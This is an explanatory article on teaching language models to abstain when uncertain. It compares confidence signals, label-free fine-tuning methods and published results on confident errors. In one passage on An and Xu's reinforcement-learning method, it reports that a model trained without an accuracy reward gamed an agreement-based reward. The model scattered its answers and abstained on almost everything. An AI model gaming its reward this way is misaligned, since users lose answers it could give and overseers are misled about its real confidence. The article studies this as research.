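# Can a language model learn to abstain from its own uncertainty without entrenching its confident errors?

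## What does it mean for a model to abstain honestly?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It answers nearly every factual question it is asked, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. A model abstains when it declines to answer, for example by writing "I don't know". The term applies only to questions that have a right answer which the model may not know, so it excludes refusals on safety grounds and questions that nobody could answer.

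The idea that a model should sometimes abstain is much older than chatbots. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow, whose 1970 rules weighed the penalty for a wrong classification against the penalty for declining to classify, and to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), who described a trade-off between how much a system answers and how often it errs. Newer work tries to teach a language model when to abstain by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples. The examples are picked by the model's own uncertainty, so no one has to mark answers right or wrong, which is slow and expensive. But a model can be certain and wrong, and if no one checks the answers, this method cannot separate confident errors from confident correct answers.

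### Coverage and error rate

Coverage is the share of questions a model answers. The error rate, which the literature calls risk, is the share of those answers that are wrong. Abstaining lowers coverage, usually in exchange for a lower error rate, and this trade-off is easy to misjudge.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of two models. A cautious model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while a bold one answers 80% and gets 90% right. Over all questions, the cautious model gives a wrong answer 0.05% of the time and a right answer 4.95% of the time, compared with 8% and 72% for the bold one. These rates don't show which model abstains better, because the bold one might also reach 99% if it kept only its most confident 5% of answers. A fair comparison has to hold coverage (the share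 of questions answered) fixed. Zhang and colleagues point out that even random abstention lowers the share of questions a model gets wrong, without improving any of its decisions.

Accuracy on the answered questions alone is also an inadequate measure, because it doesn't account for how many questions a model answers. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a model that answers all of 2,500 questions and a fine-tuned version that answers only ten of them, both with 70% accuracy. The two models score the same on this measure, though the fine-tuned one is nearly useless.

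In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions. When it had to choose an answer, it was right on 63.7%. When it could also abstain, and was warned that some questions might have no correct answer, it was right on 30.0%, wrong on 13.4%, and abstained on 56.6%. The error rate among answered questions fell only from 36.3% to 30.9%. Abstaining at random at the same rate would have left about 15.8% of all questions answered wrongly, so GPT-4o chose which questions to abstain on only modestly better than chance.

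One direct way to test whether a model abstains on the questions it would get wrong is to require a guess after each abstention. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this, then computes the share of would-be errors the model withheld and the share of right answers it still gave. A model that abstains indiscriminately withholds right answers at the same rate as errors.

### Four confidence signals

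To abstain on the questions it would get wrong, a model needs a confidence signal, a number that comes from the model alone and should track whether its answer is right. Four such signals recur in this literature.

**Mean log-probability** is the average of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens it writes. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 scores −0.16, while a less confident one with 0.5 and 0.4 scores −0.80. Averaging rather than summing keeps long answers from looking doubtful merely because they are long. However, the score mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning. If a model splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", each version scores lower even though the model is confident about the city.

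**Agreement among samples.** A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) defines agreement as the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. If seven out of ten match, agreement is 0.7.

**Semantic entropy.** This signal measures how far the meanings of the sampled answers spread. In the method of Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the model first produces several answers, typically ten. A second language model then sorts them into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. The last step computes the entropy over the groups. In the simplest version, which only counts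 answers, the formula for M samples with nᵢ of them in group i is

SE = −Σ (nᵢ/M) ln(nᵢ/M)

For ten samples it works out as follows.

| How the ten samples split | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |
| 7–3 | −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) | 0.61 |
| 4–3–3 | −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) | 1.09 |

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum entropy, 2.30. Unlike agreement, entropy also depends on how the dissenting answers are spread. A 7–1–1–1 split has the same agreement as a 7–3 split, 0.7, but its entropy is higher, at 0.94, because the three dissenting answers all differ. Sorting answers by meaning can go wrong. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, the question was when a television service launched, and the model sometimes gave a full date and sometimes just the year. The method put these in separate groups and flagged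 a correct answer as uncertain.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show the model its own proposed answer, ask whether it is (A) True or (B) False, and use the probability of "(A)", called P(True), as a measure of confidence. When the prompt contained nothing else, P(True) tended to be near 0.5. The signal improved when the prompt also listed other answers the model had sampled, and its calibration improved when the prompt included worked examples. Those examples mark each answer as true or false, so that version, unlike the basic one, needs human labels.

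### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can be good in two largely unrelated ways, calibration and discrimination. It is calibrated if, among answers with confidence 0.8, about 80% are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, weighted by bin size. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

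A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) reports a similar case, in which Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a curve from raw confidence to the probability of being right, narrowed a Llama model's confidences to between 0.56 and 0.61. Calibration error dropped to 0.021, which looks excellent, but AUROC was 0.481, slightly worse than chance.

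The most common correction is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found to be the simplest method and often the most effective. It divides the model's raw scores by one constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this amounts to raising every probability to a fixed power and rescaling so that they sum to one. If a model gives its preferred answers to two yes-or-no questions probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90, a temperature of 2 lowers them to 0.91 and 0.75 but keeps them in the same order.

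Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested temperature scaling on six language models deciding whether to flag content as unsafe. All six were overconfident, and fitting one temperature per model cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The ranking by confidence did not change, so the curve of error rate against coverage did not change either. With more than two options, the ranking is not strictly guaranteed to stay the same, since a shared temperature can swap two questions whose remaining probability is spread differently across the other options. In practice the ranking barely changes, and the changes don't necessarily help. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* found that temperature scaling lowered AUROC by 0.006 to 0.017.

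Abstention depends on discrimination, because a threshold uses only the order of the questions by confidence and can be adjusted if it falls in the wrong place. Rescaling preserves that order, so it cannot move a confident wrong answer below the right answers around it. This kind of calibration also needs labels, since the temperature is fitted on questions with known answers.

Across 30 pairings of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy ordered answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True). Those models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and are now several generations old. Kumaran and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Abstaining whenever those probabilities fell below a threshold should therefore have picked out errors considerably better than the prompted model's own abstentions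 did, which suggests that a model can have a usable signal without acting on it well.

### Honesty and accuracy

Suppose someone injured in an accident asks a model how long they have to file a claim (a case adapted from Zong and colleagues). The model answers "two years" in all ten samples, but the limit is one year. The answer faithfully reflects the model's state, since the samples show no sign of doubt, but the person who relies on it may lose the claim.

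By most definitions, a model is honest when it states a wrong answer that it gives consistently. *Truthful AI* (2021) separated truthfulness, where statements match the world, from honesty, where statements match what the system believes, but conceded that it was unclear what beliefs the models of the time could be said to have. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition of a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions, with no pressure to lie. Lying means contradicting that answer with the aim of being believed. A wrong answer repeated ten times out of ten fits this definition of belief fairly well, so stating it is not a lie but an error that *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) would call incompetence.

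Researchers use the word "honesty" differently. Kadavath and colleagues treat it as a broad term that also covers truthfulness and calibration. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, hold that a model can sometimes be wrong and still be epistemically honest, but one of their benchmark's scores falls with every unqualified wrong answer, whatever confidence the model attaches to it. This is hard to avoid in a test that looks only at behaviour, because a sincere mistake and a bluff look the same in the output.

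In the narrow sense that is useful for abstention, a model abstains honestly when it answers where its confidence signal is high and declines where the signal is low. It can fail by bluffing or by withholding what it knows. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) calls the two requirements self-knowledge (declining when a question is beyond what the model knows) and self-expression (producing the right answer when the model has it).

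If models were never confidently wrong, honesty in this sense would be nearly enough for accuracy. Some early work assumed something close to this. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) supposed that when a common model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely making something up than repeating a false belief it has learned, and set false beliefs aside. Made-up answers tend to vary from sample to sample, which is why semantic entropy detects them. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that their method does not help when training on erroneous data, such as common misconceptions, has made a model consistently wrong.

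### Four kinds of question

Questions can be sorted by confidence and correctness into four cells. "Sure" means that the confidence signal is on the safe side of a chosen threshold, such as a semantic entropy of 0.5 or less, which includes splits of 10–0 and 9–1. The numbers are invented and assume 1,000 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sure** | 520 | 130 | 650 |
| **Unsure** | 100 | 250 | 350 |
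| **Total** | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

Treated as a bare sure-or-unsure verdict, this signal has an AUROC of about 0.75, so it is neither unusually good nor unusually bad.

Suppose the model follows the threshold rule perfectly, answering all 650 sure questions and abstaining on all 350 unsure ones. Coverage is 65%, and the error rate among answered questions falls from 38% to 20%. Abstaining removes all 250 unsure errors, along with 100 right answers. Random abstention at the same coverage would leave about 247 errors, while the rule leaves 130, but the rule does not remove any of the sure errors.

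A stricter threshold has limited benefit because it cannot remove self-consistent errors, in which the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. Suppose that 90 of the 130 wrong answers are of this kind, and that 420 of the 520 right answers are just as unanimous. Lowering the entropy threshold to zero then leaves 510 answers, of which 18% are wrong. This discards another 100 right answers to remove 40 wrong ones. The remaining answers all have an entropy of exactly zero, so no threshold on entropy can separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Better calibration would not help either, because it would correctly assign a confidence of about 0.82 to all 510.

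Those 130 questions are the model's blind spot for this signal and threshold. Another signal would place the boundary elsewhere and might flag some of them.

So far the model has only followed the rule. Training on the rule also changes the model whose uncertainty defined the cells. In the recipe of Tjandra and colleagues, the model learns to answer "I don't know" to the questions it was unsure about and to repeat its earlier answer to the ones it was sure about. The 130 wrong answers therefore become training targets along with the 520 right ones. After training, the sure-and-wrong cell might stay at 130. It might grow if the model's samples move towards unanimity on questions where a wrong answer had led by six to four, or shrink if the model also learns to abstain on questions similar to the unsure ones.

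## How is a model trained to abstain without labels, and how well does it work?

Label-free abstention training builds its examples out of the model's own answers. In the version of Tjandra and colleagues, the procedure has five steps.

1. The model writes one standard answer to each question at a temperature of 0.1, where it nearly always picks its most probable tokens, and ten more at a temperature of 1, where the answers can vary.
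2. A second language model groups the ten answers by meaning, which gives the question's semantic entropy.
3. A threshold divides the questions into a high-entropy set and a low-entropy set.
4. Each high-entropy question gets the target "I don't know the answer". Each low-entropy question gets the model's own standard answer as its target.
5. Fine-tuning raises the probability of these targets.

Take a threshold of 0.5. If six of the ten samples name Canberra as Australia's capital and four name Sydney, the entropy is 0.67 and the target becomes "I don't know the answer". If all ten samples date an event of 1911 to 1912, the entropy is zero and the target is "1912". The kept answers are pseudo-labels, meaning training targets that a model produced and that stand in for human ones. Fine-tuning minimises

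L = −Σ log p(yₜ | question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens yₜ of every target. Nothing in this loss depends on whether a target is true, so "1912" pulls on the weights in the same way as a correct date would. What that pull does to the model is a separate matter, for a later section.

After training, the model answers each question once, so it must have learned to tell from the question alone when its samples would disagree. The method's practical appeal is that one pass replaces sampling ten answers and grouping them.

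### R-Tuning and its nearly label-free variant

The method comes from an earlier one that used labels. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model every question in a training set once. They put a question in the "certain" set if the model's answer matched the reference answer, and in the "uncertain" set if it didn't. They then wrote training text that gave the reference answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.

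The variant R-Tuning-U replaces the comparison with an uncertainty score. The model answers each question ten times, and the score is the ordinary entropy of the answers, which counts two answers as the same only if their text matches. The half of the questions with the highest entropy gets "I am unsure".

The results suggested that sorting training questions by entropy worked about as well as sorting them by correctness. Zhang, Diao and colleagues trained three models of 3 to 13 billion parameters on two datasets and tested each on familiar and unfamiliar subject areas. They measured average precision, which ranks answers by confidence and averages the share of correct ones as the cut-off moves down the ranking. R-Tuning-U scored higher than R-Tuning in eight of the twelve cases, including all six on ParaRel, a set of questions about factual relations, but only two of the six on MMLU, a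 multiple-choice exam.

However, the original R-Tuning-U still needs labels. It uses entropy only to choose the tag, and the answer before the tag is the reference answer in both halves of the data. The model therefore learns correct answers as well as when to express uncertainty. A year later, Tjandra and colleagues used R-Tuning-U as a baseline but replaced the reference answers with the model's own and the "unsure" tag with an outright abstention, so the name refers to a different procedure in each paper.

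### Semantic entropy fine-tuning

Text-matching entropy works poorly for answers longer than a few words, because a model that only varies its wording looks uncertain. Tjandra and colleagues used semantic entropy instead and tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Their questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine), Natural Questions (queries typed into Google) and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages, here asked without the passage). They used 2,000 questions from each set for training and 500 for validation, and had the model answer either in a few words or in a full sentence.

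To score the results they introduced the accuracy-engagement distance, or AED. For N questions, of which the model answers C correctly and I incorrectly,

AED = √[(I² + (N − C)²) / 2N²]

A perfect model scores 0 and one that gets everything wrong scores 1, so lower is better. A model that answers every question scores its error rate, and a model that always abstains scores 0.707. The measure does penalise a model for answering almost nothing. Of the two hypothetical models with 70% accuracy described earlier, the one that answers all 2,500 questions scores 0.30 and the one that answers ten scores 0.71.

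AED falls less than one might expect when abstention works. In the invented set of 1,000 questions from the previous section, the untrained model makes 380 errors and scores 0.380. If it followed the threshold rule perfectly, it would give 130 wrong answers and 520 right ones. Its error rate among answered questions would fall from 38% to 20%, but its AED would only fall to 0.352. A model that abstained on exactly the 380 questions it got wrong would still score 0.269.

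The averages across datasets were as follows. "In distribution" means that the test questions came from the same source as the training questions.

| Setting | Semantic entropy, grouped by a 70B model | Semantic entropy, grouped by DeBERTa | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U | Untouched model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, in distribution | 0.364 | 0.411 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.380 |
| Sentences, out of distribution | 0.406 | 0.432 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.425 |
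| Short answers, in distribution | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.467 |
| Short answers, out of distribution | 0.473 | 0.482 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.525 |

The paper's best-known figure, a reduction of up to 30.1%, is the drop in AED from 0.521 with R-Tuning-U to 0.364 in the first row, although the introduction calls it a reduction in hallucination rates. Compared with the untouched model, AED falls from 0.380 to 0.364, or about 4%.

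R-Tuning-U was very unlikely to do well in that row because it measures uncertainty about sentences by matching their text. Ten sentences with ten different wordings have an entropy of 2.30, and the highest threshold that Tjandra and colleagues tried was 2.25. Every question whose sampled sentences all differed in wording therefore became an "I don't know" example at every threshold. The 30.1% mostly reflects this problem with text matching, which the paper gives as the reason for moving to semantic entropy.

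If the untouched model answered everything, withholding exactly its errors would have lowered its score to about 0.269. Training lowered it to 0.364, roughly a seventh of the possible improvement. On short answers, training achieved a little over a quarter of the possible improvement. Both gains are real on average but uneven across datasets. SQuAD, the dataset on which the model was most often wrong, accounts for more than half of the in-distribution gain in each format. On short SQuAD answers, the untouched model scored 0.708, which is no better than never answering, so almost any sensible abstention would have helped. On short TriviaQA answers, where it started at 0.250, training made no difference.

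The gain on sentence-length answers also depended on a much larger model. Fine-tuning improved on the untouched model when Llama-3-70B-Instruct grouped the answers, but made it worse when DeBERTa, a small model that judges whether one sentence implies another, grouped them. The 70B model never marks an answer right or wrong, so it doesn't supply labels, but this version of the method relies on more than the 8B model's own uncertainty.

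Step three still requires labels. For each training set, Tjandra and colleagues trained models at nine thresholds between 0.25 and 2.25 and kept the threshold with the lowest AED on the 500 validation questions. AED counts right and wrong answers, so computing it requires reference answers. They reported the in-distribution scores on the same 500 questions, which favours the methods with a tuned threshold over the untouched model, which has none. Some differences are small enough for this to matter, such as 0.353 versus 0.354 on BioASQ sentences.

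The out-of-distribution scores don't have this problem, and on them the 70B version still beats the untouched model on average. The exception is TriviaQA with full sentences, where models that had learned to abstain on one of the other three datasets scored between 0.210 and 0.223, compared with 0.192 for the untouched model. This is probably because abstention learned on harder questions carried over to easier ones.

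### Fine-tuning on a frozen log-probability

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, use a signal that takes much less compute. The model answers each question once, always taking its most probable token, and the signal is the mean log-probability of the answer. The signal is frozen, meaning they compute it once before training and never update it. The lowest-scoring questions get the target "I'm not sure", and the rest keep the model's own answer. Fine-tuning uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

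The experiment used six open models, three Llama and three Qwen3, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It had 700 development questions and 700 test questions, drawn from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure entities. No entity appears in both halves, so a model could not do well on the test by remembering the training questions. Gemma-2-27B judged the answers. Before any training, the signal already separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.725 and 0.858.

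The main comparison is with a labelled version of the same method, which trains the model to abstain wherever its answer didn't match the reference. There are also two controls. One trains the model on its own answers to every question, with no abstentions. The other still trains the model to answer the low-confidence questions, but gives them extra weight in the loss. Except in the last column, the table shows the error rate among answered questions.

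| Model | Untrained | Own answers only | Labelled abstention | Label-free abstention | Label-free coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 74.0% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 55.3% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5% | 46.1% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 75.0% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 66.1% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
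| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 58.0% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

Random abstention would not change these error rates, so the fall from 44.5% to 16.4% means the model learned to pick out questions it would get wrong. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers does not cause this by itself, since the error rates in the first control's column stay close to those of the untrained model.

The second control is less informative. Asaria and colleagues found that putting extra weight on the doubtful questions did not change the error rate, and concluded that the gain comes from calibration rather than memorisation. (The improvement is closer to discrimination, in the sense used earlier.) But if the extra weight went to the model's own answers, as in the rest of the recipe, the model had nothing new to memorise, so an unchanged error rate is unsurprising. They also ran this control only at an early stage, on 250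 questions, with text matching instead of the judge.

The low error rates come with very low coverage. Qwen3-1.7B answers about 56 of the 700 test questions and Qwen3-4B about 63. If the answers themselves stayed the same, the six models withheld 43% to 78% of the correct answers they would otherwise have given.

#### How strong is the evidence of parity?

The confidence intervals of the labelled and label-free versions overlap on all six models. Asaria and colleagues describe the two as on a par, but note that they failed to detect a difference and did not establish equivalence. The test could only have detected a large difference. With 56 answers and an error rate of 28.6%, a 95% interval runs from about 17% to 40%. Even the largest sample, the 266 answers of Llama-3.1-8B, has a margin of error of four or five points either way. Each model also had only one training run, so the intervals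 don't include variation between runs.

The coverage match is also loose. Asaria and colleagues chose each label-free threshold to approximate the labelled model's coverage, but they report coverage of roughly 15% to 50% for the labelled models and 8% to 38% for the label-free ones. The label-free Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, at 8% and 9%, answered far fewer questions than any labelled model. Asaria and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch favours the label-free version, and it may explain why the point estimates favour that version on five of six models.

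Still, rough parity is plausible. A correctness label marks the model's answer to one particular question as wrong. On a new question about a different entity, the label-trained model has no label and must rely on the same internal signal of familiarity that the log-probability reflects, so the two versions may have the same limit.

#### Two figures that belong to another setting

Asaria and colleagues also report that the model answers 39% of all items wrongly, and that 36% of all items are wrong answers given with confidence too high for the signal to flag. These figures cannot describe the models in the table, which answer at most 38% of questions. Those models answer between 1.7% and 7.3% of all test questions wrongly (coverage multiplied by error rate).

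The same goes for their ratio of about seven abstentions on questions the model would have got wrong to every one on a question it would have got right. The error rates and coverages in the table imply ratios between 1.6, for Llama-3.1-8B, and 4.0, for Qwen3-1.7B, again assuming the answers stayed the same.

The paper does not tie either figure to a model or a coverage, but both fit a much more lenient threshold. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, starts out wrong on 59.4% of questions. To reduce wrong answers to 39% of all questions, it would have to correctly abstain on about 20%, and at seven to one it would also wrongly abstain on about 3%. It would then answer around 77% of the questions and get half of those wrong. So a user can have either the low error rates in the table or a ratio near 7:1, but not both. The 36% also depends on the threshold. It counts every error that a lenient threshold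 lets through, including many on which the model was only moderately confident, so it does not estimate how often these models are firmly wrong.

### Does training beat a simple threshold?

An obvious alternative to training is to leave the model unchanged, compute the confidence signal for each new question, and withhold the answer when the signal is low. Asaria and colleagues mention this option but choose training because the model then abstains by itself, without an external scorer, and abstention can interact with how it writes. They don't compare the two approaches. They do report that ranking answers by the frozen signal lowers the average error rate across all coverages by 7% to 28%, but this gain comes from the signal and requires no fine-tuning.

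Zhang, Wang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for a version of R-Tuning that sorts questions by correctness. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on three factual question sets. They then set a semantic entropy threshold on each untrained model so that it answered the same share of questions as its trained version. The threshold gave a lower error rate in all nine pairings of model and question set, averaging 23.6% compared with 29.0% for R-Tuning.

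Their analysis also explains what label-free training could and could not add. At coverage c, the error rate r among answers splits exactly into

r = r₀/c − A − [(1 − c)/c] × D

r₀ is the error rate of the original model when it answers everything. A is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of abstentions on questions the original model would have got wrong. In the invented example of 1,000 questions, r₀ is 0.38, c is 0.65 and A is zero, because the rule changes no answers. D is 250/350, or 0.71, and the formula gives the 20% error rate found earlier.

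Once coverage is fixed, only A and D can lower the error rate. Methods that reward correct answers during training can raise A, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the advantage of one such method over semantic entropy came from A, while its D was about the same. The label-free recipe can't raise A this way because its targets are answers the model already gives, and judging by the "own answers only" column above, A stays near zero. The recipe can only improve D, which a threshold on the untrained model also improves.

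One older result suggests the opposite. Zhang, Diao and colleagues compared R-Tuning-U with a model fine-tuned on all the reference answers, whose answers they filtered at test time by agreement among ten samples. R-Tuning-U had the higher average precision in all twelve cases, sometimes by a wide margin, such as 64.7 against 48.3 for the 7B model on familiar MMLU subjects. They found this surprising and suggested that learning to predict its own uncertainty improves a model's internal representation of easy questions. But average precision rises with accuracy as well as with ranking, and R-Tuning-U also answered more accurately. It was also trained on reference answers, so the result is weak evidence that a model trained only on its own answers would beat a threshold.

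The better argument for training is that it saves computation when users ask questions. A semantic entropy threshold needs about ten samples and a grouping step for every question, while a fine-tuned model needs one answer. This argument doesn't help the log-probability recipe much, since a model computes those probabilities anyway as it writes. A drawback of training is that the model's coverage is largely fixed and changing it means training again, whereas a threshold can be changed at any time.

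### A reward for each answer

The methods so far make one judgement per question. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) instead judges each sampled answer separately. It uses reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes those with above-average scores more likely. The model writes ten answers to each question and marks each one "sure" or "unsure". A second model then groups the answers by meaning. An answer earns a point if it is marked "sure" and its group has at least five answers, or if it is marked "unsure" and its group is smaller. If the answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, the seven should be marked "sure" and the other three "unsure". At test time, an answer marked "unsure" counts as an abstention.

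This confidence reward uses no labels, but the total reward does, because An and Xu add an accuracy reward for answers that match the reference and weight it four times as heavily. They added it because a model could otherwise earn the full confidence reward by giving the same wrong answer ten times and marking it as sure each time.

Without the accuracy reward, training went wrong in the opposite direction from entrenching confident errors. The model abstained on almost every question, because scattered wrong answers marked "unsure" earned the reward just as reliably. The model controls how much its samples agree, so it can earn a reward based on agreement by changing its answers instead of judging them better.

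An and Xu trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 15,000 ParaRel questions and also tested it on three other question sets. Their reliability score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the trained model keeps answering questions it got right before training and abstains on those it got wrong. Semantic entropy fine-tuning scored 76.6 on ParaRel, slightly above the new method's 74.3. Elsewhere it did far worse than the new method, scoring 47.7 against 70.8 on TriviaQA and 31.0 against 62.3 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

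The cause was excessive abstention. Semantic entropy fine-tuning cut the share of questions the model answered correctly from 68.4% to 24.0% on TriviaQA and from 65.3% to 9.2% on SciQ. The test prompt contributed a little, since three of its six worked examples showed abstentions, but with the same prompt the model still answered 55.3% of TriviaQA correctly before fine-tuning. Transfer was much worse here than in the experiments by Tjandra and colleagues, whose models performed reasonably well on new datasets. ParaRel is built from a limited set of relation templates, and a model that learns from such narrow material when to abstain may treat most other questions as unfamiliar.

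The finer confidence reward accounts for only part of the improvement. An and Xu also ran reinforcement learning on the data sorted by semantic entropy, and this alone raised the TriviaQA score from 47.7 to 65.0. The accuracy reward also taught the new model some answers, raising its share of correct ParaRel answers from 48.8% to 59.4%. Before training, they removed all questions with a semantic entropy below 1. With ten samples, that excludes every question on which seven or more answers initially agreed, and therefore the questions where self-consistent errors occur.

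A model can learn to state its confidence through reinforcement learning without labels. In *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the model states a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, and loses reward in proportion to the squared gap between that number and the share of samples that gave the same answer. A second reward favours the most common answer. The confidence reward only affects the tokens that state the confidence, so the model can't earn it by varying its answers, as An and Xu's model did. But if every sample gives the same wrong answer, the share is 1, and the model earns the most reward by stating a confidence of 1.

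*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* also trains stated confidence without labels, using the model's own P(True) as the target. The method cut calibration error by 56% to 78% on four small models, but this does not necessarily mean the models became better at distinguishing their correct answers from their wrong ones.

### Choosing a threshold without labels

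Asaria and colleagues' method is the only one above that trains a model to abstain without using reference answers in its targets, reward or tuning. In the main comparison, however, the label-free thresholds were set to match the labelled models' coverage. A user could pick any other coverage, but would need some way to decide which.

Developers can use a model's own confidence signal to have it decline a chosen share of questions, such as the least confident 30%, without labels. R-Tuning-U's 50% split is an example. But they can't determine the error rate among the remaining answers without checking a sample of them. A mean log-probability of −0.3 might correspond to 5% errors on one set of questions and 40% on another.

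In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) use a scoring rule with a parameter t between 0 and 1: a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t, and an abstention scores 0. A model whose answer has probability p of being right has an expected score of p − t if it answers, so it should answer only when p is above t. The threshold has a clear meaning only if p is a real probability, so they used labels to turn Qwen3-14B's P(True) into one, fitting a two-parameter curve to 500 TriviaQA questions with known answers.

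They then compared this calibrated filter with a selector trained separately on 8,000 labelled answers. On TriviaQA, the selector answered 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for the filter, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%. On Natural Questions, with the TriviaQA calibration kept, the selector still beat the filter but scored worse than a system that never answers.

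## How common are confident errors, and can any internal signal find them?

The invented example in the first section had 130 confident errors in 1,000 questions. Real counts are scarce, partly because researchers rarely separate confident errors from uncertain ones. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and 23% distinguished detecting hallucinations from estimating uncertainty. A study without that distinction cannot count the errors on which a model shows no uncertainty. The studies that do count them define confidence differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

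### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the strictest definition of a confident error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They take the model's most probable answer to a question, then sample 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. If the first answer is wrong, they call the error self-consistent when all 15 samples mean the same as the first answer, and inconsistent when any sample differs in meaning.

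Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors on SciQ and TriviaQA in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors as models grow. For example, if a small model makes 300 inconsistent errors and 60 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 100 and 60, the self-consistent share rises from 17% to 38%. Abstaining when samples disagree then removes a smaller share of the larger model's errors.

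Tan and colleagues don't identify the cause, but suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from fine-tuning. The number of self-consistent errors can also stay steady across model sizes while the questions that produce them change. A larger model may correct some of these errors but consistently give the same wrong answer to questions on which a smaller model's answers varied.

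The count also depends on the sampling temperature. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, resampled errors to which a model had given very high probability. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same wrong answer persisted in 94% of cases at a temperature of 0.2, 68% at 0.7 and 44% at 1. Tjandra and colleagues sampled at 1, so their method would probably have flagged some errors that are self-consistent by Tan and colleagues' definition. It would also have flagged more correct answers, since those also vary more at high temperatures.

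### Errors with high probability

Huang and colleagues also measured how often confident errors occur. They compared five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The models answered 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. A wrong answer counted as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95.

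Confident errors occurred on 0.2% to 0.5% of all questions before post-training and on 2.5% to 9.3% afterwards. Post-trained models also give more right answers with high probability, so the error rate among confident answers is the more useful comparison. By the paper's counts, that rate rose from about 3% or 4% to between 10% and 26%. These counts need some caution because the paper's tables disagree. One lists 1,768 confident errors for Qwen3-8B after post-training, and another lists 924. In both tables, the number of confident errors rose at least tenfold.

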